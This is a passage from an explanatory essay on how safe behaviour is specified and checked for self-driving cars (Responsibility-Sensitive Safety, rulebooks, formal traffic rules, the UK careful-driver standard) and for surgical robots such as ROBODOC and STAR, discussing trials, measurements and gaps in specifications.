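2. While braking, it covers at most another (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ.
3. The front car covers at least *v*f² / 2*b*f before it stops.
4. The safe gap *d* is the rear car's distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f

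Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the model assumes the front car brakes harder. If their speeds ever become equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 1 second and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during it, so it can cover 21.5 metres and reach 23 metres per second before it brakes. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 44.1 metres, and the safe gap is about 41 metres.

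When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must keep its acceleration within *a* during the response time and then brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again. A collision can't happen unless the gap first becomes unsafe, and a car that responds this way from that moment stops in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this result for cars travelling one behind the other. The proof is written in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step.

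RSS also avoids one source of conflicting requirements by having a car work out the required response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Choosing the inputs

The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose its inputs, and in the example that choice changes the gap by 22 metres. The choice also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,070 at the longer one.

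The front car's braking rate is an assumption about other people's cars. If the rear car keeps the 41-metre gap and the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 2.8 metres less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 13 mph. To rule out every such case, the designer would have to assume that the car in front could stop instantly, which would add 25 metres to either gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow traffic to flow normally, and they want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper that restates RSS in a logic of obligations, says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

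The proof also assumes that the car has correct information about where everyone is and how they are moving. With the inputs above, a car at 20 metres per second needs 66 or 88 metres to stop before an obstacle that isn't moving along the road. Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at about that speed when it detected Elaine Herzberg 107 metres away, so it had room to stop. But its software misclassified her as a vehicle and at times predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Given this incorrect information, RSS would have classed the situation as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors in a separate part of their model.

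Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers only part of driving. None of its five rules requires a car that has just hit someone to stay where it is, so a car could follow all of them up to a crash and then drag the person while pulling over, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a broader method that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spent above it. For harm to people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone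 still brakes, which Uber's software in Tempe was not required to do.

Two strict rules can conflict, as the host's rules about the bare table and the vase did, and leave a car with no permitted option. A rulebook avoids this by ranking outcomes without excluding any, so the car can always choose the least bad one. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. The rules can be partially ordered, meaning that some pairs have no ranking between them.

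Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and nothing is coming the other way.

| Option | Clearance missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
| Pass inside the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pass over the line | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |

With the same rules and the same measurements, the car behaves differently depending on how the rules are ranked. If avoiding delay ranks last, the car follows the cyclist, whichever of the other two rules comes first. If keeping clearance ranks first, avoiding delay second and not crossing the line third, the car crosses the line to pass. If not crossing the line ranks first, avoiding delay second and keeping clearance third, the car squeezes past inside its lane.

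Suppose avoiding delay ranks first and nobody has ranked clearance against the line. Both ways of passing are better than following, but neither is better than the other, so the rulebook leaves the choice between them to the developer. If a car were approaching, a top-ranked rule against collisions would eliminate crossing the line in every version. Censi and colleagues ran a similar test in which a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle.

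People may judge a driving decision differently depending on their perspective. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), participants watch a car cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist, then rate how well the car considered the intentions of the cyclist and of the policymaker who had the line painted.

The table also shows a drawback of strict ranking. If delay ranks last, the car will follow the cyclist for an hour rather than put one tyre over the line, because breaking a lower-ranked rule, however badly, can never outweigh breaking a higher-ranked one. A weighted sum allows such trades between rules of equal rank, but somebody has to choose the weights.

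The order of the rules can also affect how severe a crash is. In another of Censi and colleagues' tests, the planning software registered two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close to avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second order protects the company from blame but leads to a faster crash. Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not decide such priorities alone, and that national or global regulations should set the important ones after public debate.

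Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Adding a rule preserves all earlier decisions only if the new rule has the lowest priority, which is wrong for most safety rules.

Even a longer list can contain gaps. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, including a required distance from cyclists that starts at 1.5 metres and increases with speed. But its entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no behaviour can violate.

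*ScenicRules* (2026) tested a rulebook against human preferences between pairs of driving paths and found that it agreed with people about 81% of the time. Perfect agreement is unlikely because an individual typically agrees with the group's preference only about 84% of the time. Some of the rulebook's disagreements with people arose because its default version favoured swerves and lane changes that kept the car further from pedestrians, while people mostly preferred the car to hold its course. Rulebooks written for particular situations matched people's preferences better than a single general one, so even a complete order may not suit every situation.

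### Translating traffic law into logic

Other researchers start from existing law. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) lists several direct translations of Germany's road traffic regulations into formal logic. Many such translations use temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold, or must eventually happen, within a given time. For example, a rule might require a car to stay more than 1.5 metres from a cyclist for the next ten seconds.

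A program can check a rule written in temporal logic and also measure how close the car comes to breaking it. If the rule requires at least 1.5 metres and the closest predicted distance is 1.8 metres, the car has 30 centimetres to spare. A shrinking margin can warn of a violation before it happens. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists this measurement among the advantages of temporal logic.

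The translation can still be wrong. The survey illustrates temporal logic with the rule "if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection". Read literally, this lets a car stop and then drive through while the light is still red, much as Waymo's cars did at school buses. Exceptions are another difficulty, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) handles with default rules. By default, the car has the right of way at a junction, but a higher-priority rule removes it if the light is red.

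Researchers now also use language models to translate traffic rules into formal ones. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and an older model to turn German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. This could make formal rules much less work to write, but somebody still has to check that each formula means what the law means.

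### Whether people can check a formal specification

Researchers often assume that people can do this checking because a formula, unlike a neural network, has parts with defined meanings. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested that assumption in *STL*, whose title stands for both "signal temporal logic" and "surprisingly tricky logic". They gave 62 adults specifications for a simple game of capture the flag played on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team's players, who never moved.

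Each participant saw 30 specifications and had to decide, for each one, whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it permitted a plan that lost. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored 50% on average. People preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem.

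Participants usually recognized valid specifications but usually failed to spot those that permitted a loss. This is a dangerous kind of error, because someone who misses an under-specified instruction approves a system that can fail while following its rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the specification allowed.

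Knowledge of formal methods helped somewhat. But the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would be a poor guide for anyone relying on their approval.

The result counts against the claim that formal rules are readable simply because they are formal. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made some version of this claim, and none had tested it on anyone besides the paper's own authors. The result doesn't give an error rate for engineers who check driving rules, because the game was new to everyone, the participants had little at stake, and even experts in formal logic may rarely check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification allows, and training them as auditors to look for ways to break the rules.

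The machine-checked proof of RSS doesn't remove this problem. As with the verified programs Brooks discussed, people still have to judge whether the model's assumptions and rules are right.

### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead compares the car with a human driver. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety overall. This is already the legal standard for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

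The statement is not yet in force. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK, the department will analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects it to reach Parliament in 2027.

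The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft, sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher, though that is already above the average driver. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably, taking particular care around vulnerable road users, and driving autonomously only within the limits of the car's design.

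The draft doesn't define "careful and competent". The department asked for evidence and reports that no clear definition emerged, because most people answered with examples of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

An automated car can be compared with a human driver even in situations that nobody has written a rule for. Exponent could conclude that an attentive human would not have driven on after the Cruise crash, even though no rule in the car's design required it to wait. Courts fill gaps in contracts in a similar way.

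But the draft principles are vague. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft asks cars only to "seek to minimise" risk and to be "considerate around" vulnerable people, which they consider weaker than the standard itself. techUK supports the draft but wants further guidance. The ten principles also have no order of priority. In the cyclist example, one principle requires the car to obey the road markings and another requires it to look after the cyclist, and the draft doesn't settle which comes first.

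The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results, the benchmark data are uneven, and collision figures become available only after the cars are on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a much lower target would require more driving than a new fleet can provide.

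### How the three standards compare

| | RSS | Rulebook | Careful and competent driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact once somebody sets the inputs | Exact once somebody has defined and ranked the rules | Depends on judgement |
| Coverage | Avoiding collisions | Whatever somebody has written a rule for | In principle, all of driving |
| Who settles disputes | Regulators set the inputs, and records of the cars' movements then decide | Regulators set the main priorities, and developers set the rest | The transport secretary before approval, and a regulator afterwards |
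| Can a breach show before a crash? | Yes, as a failure to respond to an unsafe gap | Yes, for any rule that the car can measure | Partly, through driving tests and reports of bad driving |

The last row matters most for safety, because a standard can't prevent a crash if a breach can be detected only afterward. RSS and rulebooks do well on this measure because a computer can check them many times a second, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. The legal standard covers more, but a person usually has to apply it, and two careful people may disagree.

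The standards can also be combined. A rulebook could include the RSS gap, and regulators could use the legal standard to choose the formula's inputs, for example by asking how hard a careful driver expects the car in front to brake. That question is narrower than asking what good driving is, and measurements of real traffic could help answer it.

### Driving models without explicit rules

Some newer systems contain no written rules of the road. These end-to-end driving models are neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, and they learn largely from recordings of human driving. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on deriving driving requirements from traffic law, cites two examples, AutoVLA and ORION, which add language to the model's inputs or reasoning.

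In such a system, the recordings largely take the place of a written specification. The system can learn habits from them that nobody could put into words, such as how to edge into a busy junction, but it also learns the drivers' bad habits. To address this, the tenth principle of the British draft is that data from human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

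Engineers can check what the network proposes to do, even though they can't look up its rule for cyclists. RSS applies to a car's movements however the car chose them, and a rulebook can score a learned model's path like any other. Censi and colleagues let a car learn details from data, such as its preferred clearance, while keeping fixed safety rules at the top of the priority order. This kind of check protects only against violations of the rules it contains. A check containing only the RSS gap would let a learned model drive past a stopped school bus as long as the car kept a safe distance from the children.

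## Robots that mill bone and sew bowel

A good result is easier to define in bone milling than in driving. A surgeon can draw the exact cavity an implant needs in the bone and check on an X-ray afterwards whether the implant sits where it should. ROBODOC, a robot that hospitals began using in the 1990s, milled such cavities for hip replacements. By March 2001, one hospital in Frankfurt had used it in more than 3,800 operations.

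In a hip replacement, the surgeon replaces the ball at the top of the thigh bone with a new one on a metal stem, which fits into the bone's shaft. Some stems are cemented in place, but others have to fit tightly because they depend on bone growing into their surface. According to the review *Evidence for robots*, the milling robot is meant to produce a perfect fit, which would improve this growth and reduce failures and thigh pain.

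### From scan to cavity

A ROBODOC operation had three stages.

1. **Planning.** The patient had a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image. On a planning computer called ORTHODOC, the surgeon chose a stem and positioned a model of it inside the image of the bone. This fixed the shape and position of the cavity.
2. **Registration.** The robot had to find out where the bone on the operating table lay relative to the bone in the scan. At first, surgeons put metal pins into the bone before the scan, and the robot located the same pins during the operation. A version introduced in 1998 matched the surface of the bone to a model made from the scan.
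3. **Milling.** The team clamped the leg in place, and a rotating cutter removed bone along the planned path while the surgeon watched. The surgeon then inserted the stem.

Registration works because bone is rigid. Suppose the pins are at points *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ in the scan, and the robot finds them at *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. The software looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimize the sum of |*Rp*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|². Three numbers describe the rotation and three describe the shift. Those six numbers place every point of the plan in the real bone, so an error in them affects the whole cavity. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, the far end of a 150 mm stem ends up 2.6 mm out of place.

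### The trial of 2003

Surgeons had often assumed that a better fit would help patients, but no prospective trial had shown it, according to Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*. They randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery with the same type of stem and followed them for two years.

| | Robot | By hand |
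|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Mean difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Mean angle between stem and bone shaft | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Mean length of operation | 107 min | 82 min |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

As its makers had promised, the robot left the legs closer to equal length and the stems straighter. But the new ball came out of its socket in 18% of the robot group and 4% of the manual group, and eight patients in the robot group needed another operation for repeated dislocations or a pronounced limp. (The last row leaves out two manual patients who had repeat surgery for infections.) During the repeat operations, surgeons found that the tendon of the gluteus medius had torn. This muscle on the side of the hip pulls the leg outwards and keeps the pelvis level when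 a person stands on one leg.

The robot group shrank from 74 patients to 61 because the system failed in 13 operations and the surgeons had to finish by hand. Leaving those patients out weakens the comparison, since random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. But their exclusion doesn't explain the difference in dislocation rates. Even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be 15%, still about four times the manual rate.

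The usual scores for pain and movement showed little sign of a problem. The robot group did better on one of them, the Mayo score, at six and twelve months, and by two years no score differed significantly between the groups. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a systematic review, gives the two-year averages on another, the Harris score, as 85.9 with the robot and 83.6 by hand. A hospital that looked only at X-rays and average scores would have had no reason to stop using the robot.

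### Was the muscle missing from the plan?

ROBODOC's plan specified the shape to cut inside the thigh bone but included nothing about the muscle that the cutter had to get past. The gluteus medius attaches to the bone right beside the place where the stem goes in. A surgeon who shapes the cavity by hand can see the tendon and work around it, so nobody has to write down that the tendon should survive. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations. If they were right, the robot met a specification that omitted something every surgeon in the room knew was important.

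The trial doesn't establish what damaged the muscle. The cutter may have done it, and so may the clamp that holds the leg. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, a study of how patients walk, points out that the rigid clamp keeps the leg turned outwards and pulled as far as possible across the body, which may itself impair the muscles on the side of the hip. The surgeons' route to the joint may also have contributed. According to *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, a review of randomised trials, Honl's surgeons went in from the front and side, close to the gluteus medius, while an American trial published in 1998 used a route from behind. The route can't be the whole explanation, because Honl's manual patients did much better, but it may have left too little room for a robot. Only two surgeons took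 part, at one hospital, so their technique may have mattered too.

The torn tendons are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because surgeons saw them only when they reopened the hip, mostly in patients who already had a limp or dislocations. Nobody knows how many of the other patients in either group had the same injury.

Other results are mixed. The walking study compared 25 ROBODOC patients with 25 conventional ones and 40 healthy volunteers. Six months after surgery, neither group of patients walked normally, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved the leg outwards. The American trial found no difference in function, and three thigh bones broke in its conventional group and none in its robot group. But when surgeons used CASPAR, another milling robot, the muscles of the operated hip recovered to 76% of the function of those on the other hip, against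 94% after conventional surgery. Later trials in the systematic review mostly report small differences. In one of them, patients scored 97 out of 100 ten years after robotic surgery and 96 ten years after surgery by hand.

Robotic milling therefore doesn't have to damage the muscle, and the injury more likely came from how the team opened the hip and held the leg for the machine. A requirement was still missing, but from the surgical procedure as much as from the drawing of the cavity. A better scan or a more accurate cutter would not have helped. The omitted-attributes theorem applies only loosely, since ROBODOC followed a fixed plan and never searched for ways to improve the fit by sacrificing muscle.

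### Tissue that won't keep still

Six numbers can't describe where a piece of bowel is, because it stretches and folds, moves as the patient breathes, and changes shape with each stitch. A plan that a surgeon drew on a scan the day before would be useless. Strickland explains in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that existing surgical machines mostly avoid this problem because they operate on parts of the body that the team can hold in place, such as a leg, an eye or a head.

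The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together two cut ends of intestine, an operation called anastomosis. Ryan Decker, an engineer on the project, compared it to repairing a garden hose, because the stitches have to be tight and regular to prevent leaks. Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the early work, told reporters that a significant leak raises the patient's risk of dying by three to ten times, according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*.

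The newer version of STAR does keyhole surgery, working through small cuts with long instruments and a camera. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

1. A surgeon finds the loop of bowel, cuts it, hangs the two ends side by side on threads and puts fluorescent markers on the corners.
2. The operator asks for a plan. A neural network watches the markers until the tissue pauses between breaths, and the camera system then builds a three-dimensional model of the surface.
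3. The software places stitches between the markers, 3 mm apart. It offers one plan with even spacing and another with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also predicts whether the tool would hit the tissue.
4. The operator chooses a plan and approves it.
5. The robot times its approach so that it arrives during a pause in breathing. The tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle takes half a second to go through. A human assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.
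6. The camera checks the markers again. If any has moved more than 3 mm, which is over half the width of the tool's jaw, the software recommends a new plan.
7. If a stitch misses, or catches only one of the two layers, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats it.

ROBODOC made one plan and followed it without rechecking, while STAR checks after every stitch whether its plan is still valid. However, STAR has no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw before the needle fires, so a person has to watch for this. The network that tracks breathing was right about 90% of the time in recordings from live pigs.

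The spacing and the tension came from people too. "We programmed the best surgeon's techniques, based on consensus and physics, into the machine," Kim told reporters. Other researchers have trained surgical robots on recordings of surgeons at work, without writing such rules.

### What the animal studies measured

Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, tested an earlier version of STAR on pig bowel in the laboratory and in four living pigs. The surgery was open, with the bowel held steady outside the body. For comparison, experienced surgeons sewed bowel by hand, by keyhole surgery and with da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon controls entirely from a console.

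STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, and its joins held nearly twice as much pressure before leaking, Scientific American reported. It misplaced the needle about as often as the surgeons, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). STAR took 35 minutes, compared with 8 by hand, though Medical News Today adds that surgeons often need 30 to 90 minutes to do the same job by keyhole surgery.

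News reports said that STAR had worked on its own 60% of the time, but they differed on what the percentage measured. Strickland described it as the share of trials, and GeekWire as the share of time in which surgeons made no changes to the program. Saeidi and colleagues later specified that 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. Surgeons still opened the abdomen, cut the bowel and painted on the markers in every case.

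Blake Hannaford, who ran a surgical robotics laboratory at the University of Washington and had no part in the study, called it a breakthrough but doubted its medical value. He pointed out that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which do the job in seconds.

In the 2022 study, Saeidi and colleagues compared the keyhole version with four surgeons on artificial bowel. A motor moved the bowel to imitate breathing, and they pulled it out of shape three times during each test.

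| | STAR | Keyhole surgery by hand | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Mean time | 55 min | 51 min | 32 min |

STAR needed far fewer extra attempts, which matters because each one makes another hole in the tissue. It got 83% of its stitches right the first time, and most of the corrections were at the corners.

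Whether STAR was more consistent than the surgeons depends on the measure. Saeidi and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the mean, reasoning that small gaps tend to vary less. By that measure STAR was much more consistent. In millimetres, though, the surgeons using da Vinci varied less than STAR and also sewed more closely. A da Vinci gap two standard deviations wider than average would be 2.88 mm, which is still narrower than STAR's average gap. If leaks start at the widest gaps, STAR's greater consistency may not mean a better seal. But closer sewing isn't always better, since too many stitches can cut off blood to the edges. The researchers had given STAR a target of 3 mm and told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient, so a score for evenness is a better test of whether STAR followed its instructions than of whether the surgeons followed theirs.

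### Four pigs and a control

Saeidi and colleagues then operated on four living pigs with STAR and on one by hand, and examined the joins a week later. They stopped each pressure test at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope.

| Pig | Stitches | Corrections | Pressure reached (psi) | Change in weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 | +3.7 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 0.12 | +1.9 |
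| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 1.2 (limit) | −1.8 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 (limit) | −1.7 |
| By hand | 21 | 9 | 1.2 (limit) | +2.0 |

Two of STAR's four joins gave way at a fifth of the limit or less. Saeidi and colleagues nevertheless write that the robot could match expert surgeons in making joins that don't leak. They report an average of 0.69 psi, which combines two failures with two tests that ended before anything failed. De Momi and Segato repeat the claim in their commentary, *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*, but point out that there was only one manual operation for comparison. The data also can't show that STAR did worse, because a single control would still pass half the time if half of all hand-sewn joins failed early.

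The number of corrections didn't predict the strength of the join. The pig with the fewest corrections had one of the weak joins, and the pig with the most had one of the strong ones. Stronger joins in the pressure test didn't go with weight gain either, as the two pigs with weak joins gained weight and the two with strong joins lost it. Four animals are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures don't support using any one of the measures in place of the others.

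Live tissue also made the robot less independent. In the pigs, STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt, and for safety a person adjusted its starting position and approved each firing of the needle. Saeidi and colleagues report that 83% of the sewing was autonomous, but that figure comes from the artificial bowel. Both percentages count stitches that needed no correction, so neither measures how much of the operation went ahead without a human decision.

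### What only healing shows

A surgeon can measure the gaps between stitches as soon as the last knot is tied, and can test the join under pressure a few minutes later. Both checks are useful, but Saeidi and colleagues list other factors that determine whether a join holds, including the blood supply, contamination and the surgeon's own decisions. STAR's plan covers the position of the stitches. Artificial bowel has no blood supply, so tests on it can't detect a join that seals perfectly at first but fails later because the tissue at its edges dies.

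ROBODOC's early tests had the same limitation. *Evidence for robots* describes an experiment on 14 thigh bones from cadavers, in which the robot reproduced the planned rotation of the stem more accurately than surgeons did by hand. Accuracy was the right thing to measure in that experiment, but tests on cadaver bones couldn't show whether patients would limp after surgery.

The results from the pigs partly filled this gap. Under the microscope, their joins showed no observable difference in healing or inflammation from the one sewn by hand over the first week. But scar tissue can keep narrowing the passage for much longer, and patients care more about digestion and pain than about stitches. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, concludes that no single measure is enough and that researchers need a scorecard covering technical performance, safety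 and clinical results.

### Levels of autonomy and the surgeon's remaining work

Researchers grade surgical robots by how much they do and decide on their own. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applies a five-level scale to 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found in a search that ran to December 2023.

| Level | Division of work | Cleared robots |
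|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and the robot carries it out | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and the surgeon chooses or approves it | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a human | 0 |

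The three robots at level 3 take prostate samples, harvest hair for transplants and mill bone, but none of them sews. The bone-milling robot, TSolution One, is ROBODOC's successor. Like them, STAR offers plans for a person to choose from, so it fits level 3, but it remains experimental. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a recent review, still calls it the most advanced example in preclinical work.

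Reviews don't always agree on the grades. *Surgery 4.0*, another review, puts supervised bone milling at level 4, because the robot cuts by itself after the surgeon approves the plan. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, because a surgeon still has to approve. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that avoids this dispute by considering separately who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. With ROBODOC, the surgeon drew the plan and watched, and the robot only cut. STAR generates plans and sews, a person selects a plan, and both monitor.

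Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's level doesn't measure how dangerous it is, since the risk depends on the operation. Clearance doesn't always mean that a robot has been through a trial like Honl's, either. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical test data, though these included all three at level 3. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 by a route that requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

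Surgeons still decide whether a patient needs the operation, open the body, prepare the tissue, approve the plan and take over when the machine fails, as Honl's surgeons had to in 13 of 74 cases. They also have to protect everything the plan leaves out. Lee and colleagues think making the surgeon responsible for the final decision may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. The hip trial suggests that it can be inadequate even at level 3, because approving an accurate plan for a bone doesn't involve checking what will happen to the muscle beside it.

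## Robots that remove a gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut two tubes and leave a third intact. The gallbladder stores bile, a digestive fluid that the liver makes. The cystic duct connects the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which carries bile to the intestine, and the cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. The surgeon puts metal clips on the cystic duct and the cystic artery and cuts each of them between the clips. The third tube, the common bile duct, lies close by. Through a keyhole camera it can look much like the cystic duct, especially when fat or inflamed tissue hides the place where the two meet.

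Many of the worst injuries happen because a surgeon mistakes one duct for the other. Bile then leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver, and the patient may need a major operation to connect what is left of the duct to the bowel. Some patients have repeated infections or lasting liver damage. Most estimates of the injury rate are around a few per thousand operations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year. At a rate of three per thousand, that would mean more than 2,000 injuries a year.

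A steady hand doesn't prevent this mistake, since a surgeon can place a perfect clip on the wrong tube.

### The critical view of safety

In 1995 the American surgeon Steven Strasberg and his colleagues introduced a check to perform before clipping anything, the critical view of safety. *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* lists its three criteria:

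1. The surgeon has cleared all the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver and the main duct coming out of the liver.
2. Two tubes, and only two, enter the gallbladder.
3. The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the cystic plate, the layer of tissue that lies between it and the liver.

Each criterion earns up to two points. If the total is five or six, the surgeon may clip and cut. If it is four or less, the surgeon should dissect further or switch to a fallback, such as removing only part of the gallbladder.

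This check works by elimination, so it doesn't require recognising the cystic duct by its appearance. The common bile duct doesn't enter the gallbladder. If exactly two tubes enter it, and no tissue remains that could hide another, they should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The criteria still require judgement, for example about how much fat can remain in the triangle for it to count as cleared.

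### How well surgeons agree

*Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* compared the scores that a surgeon and a trainee surgeon gave to each of 283 videos. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if the differences between raters are much larger than the differences between operations. The coefficient was 0.632 for the total score, which the study classes as good, and 0.508 for the clearing of the triangle, which it classes as fair.

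These figures describe the reliability of the two raters' average score. If that average has a reliability coefficient of *r*, a single rater's score has a coefficient of *r* / (2 − *r*), which is 0.46 for the total and 0.34 for the triangle. Those values are fair and poor, respectively, on the study's own scale. Some of the disagreement may come from the residents' inexperience, so two senior surgeons might agree more often.

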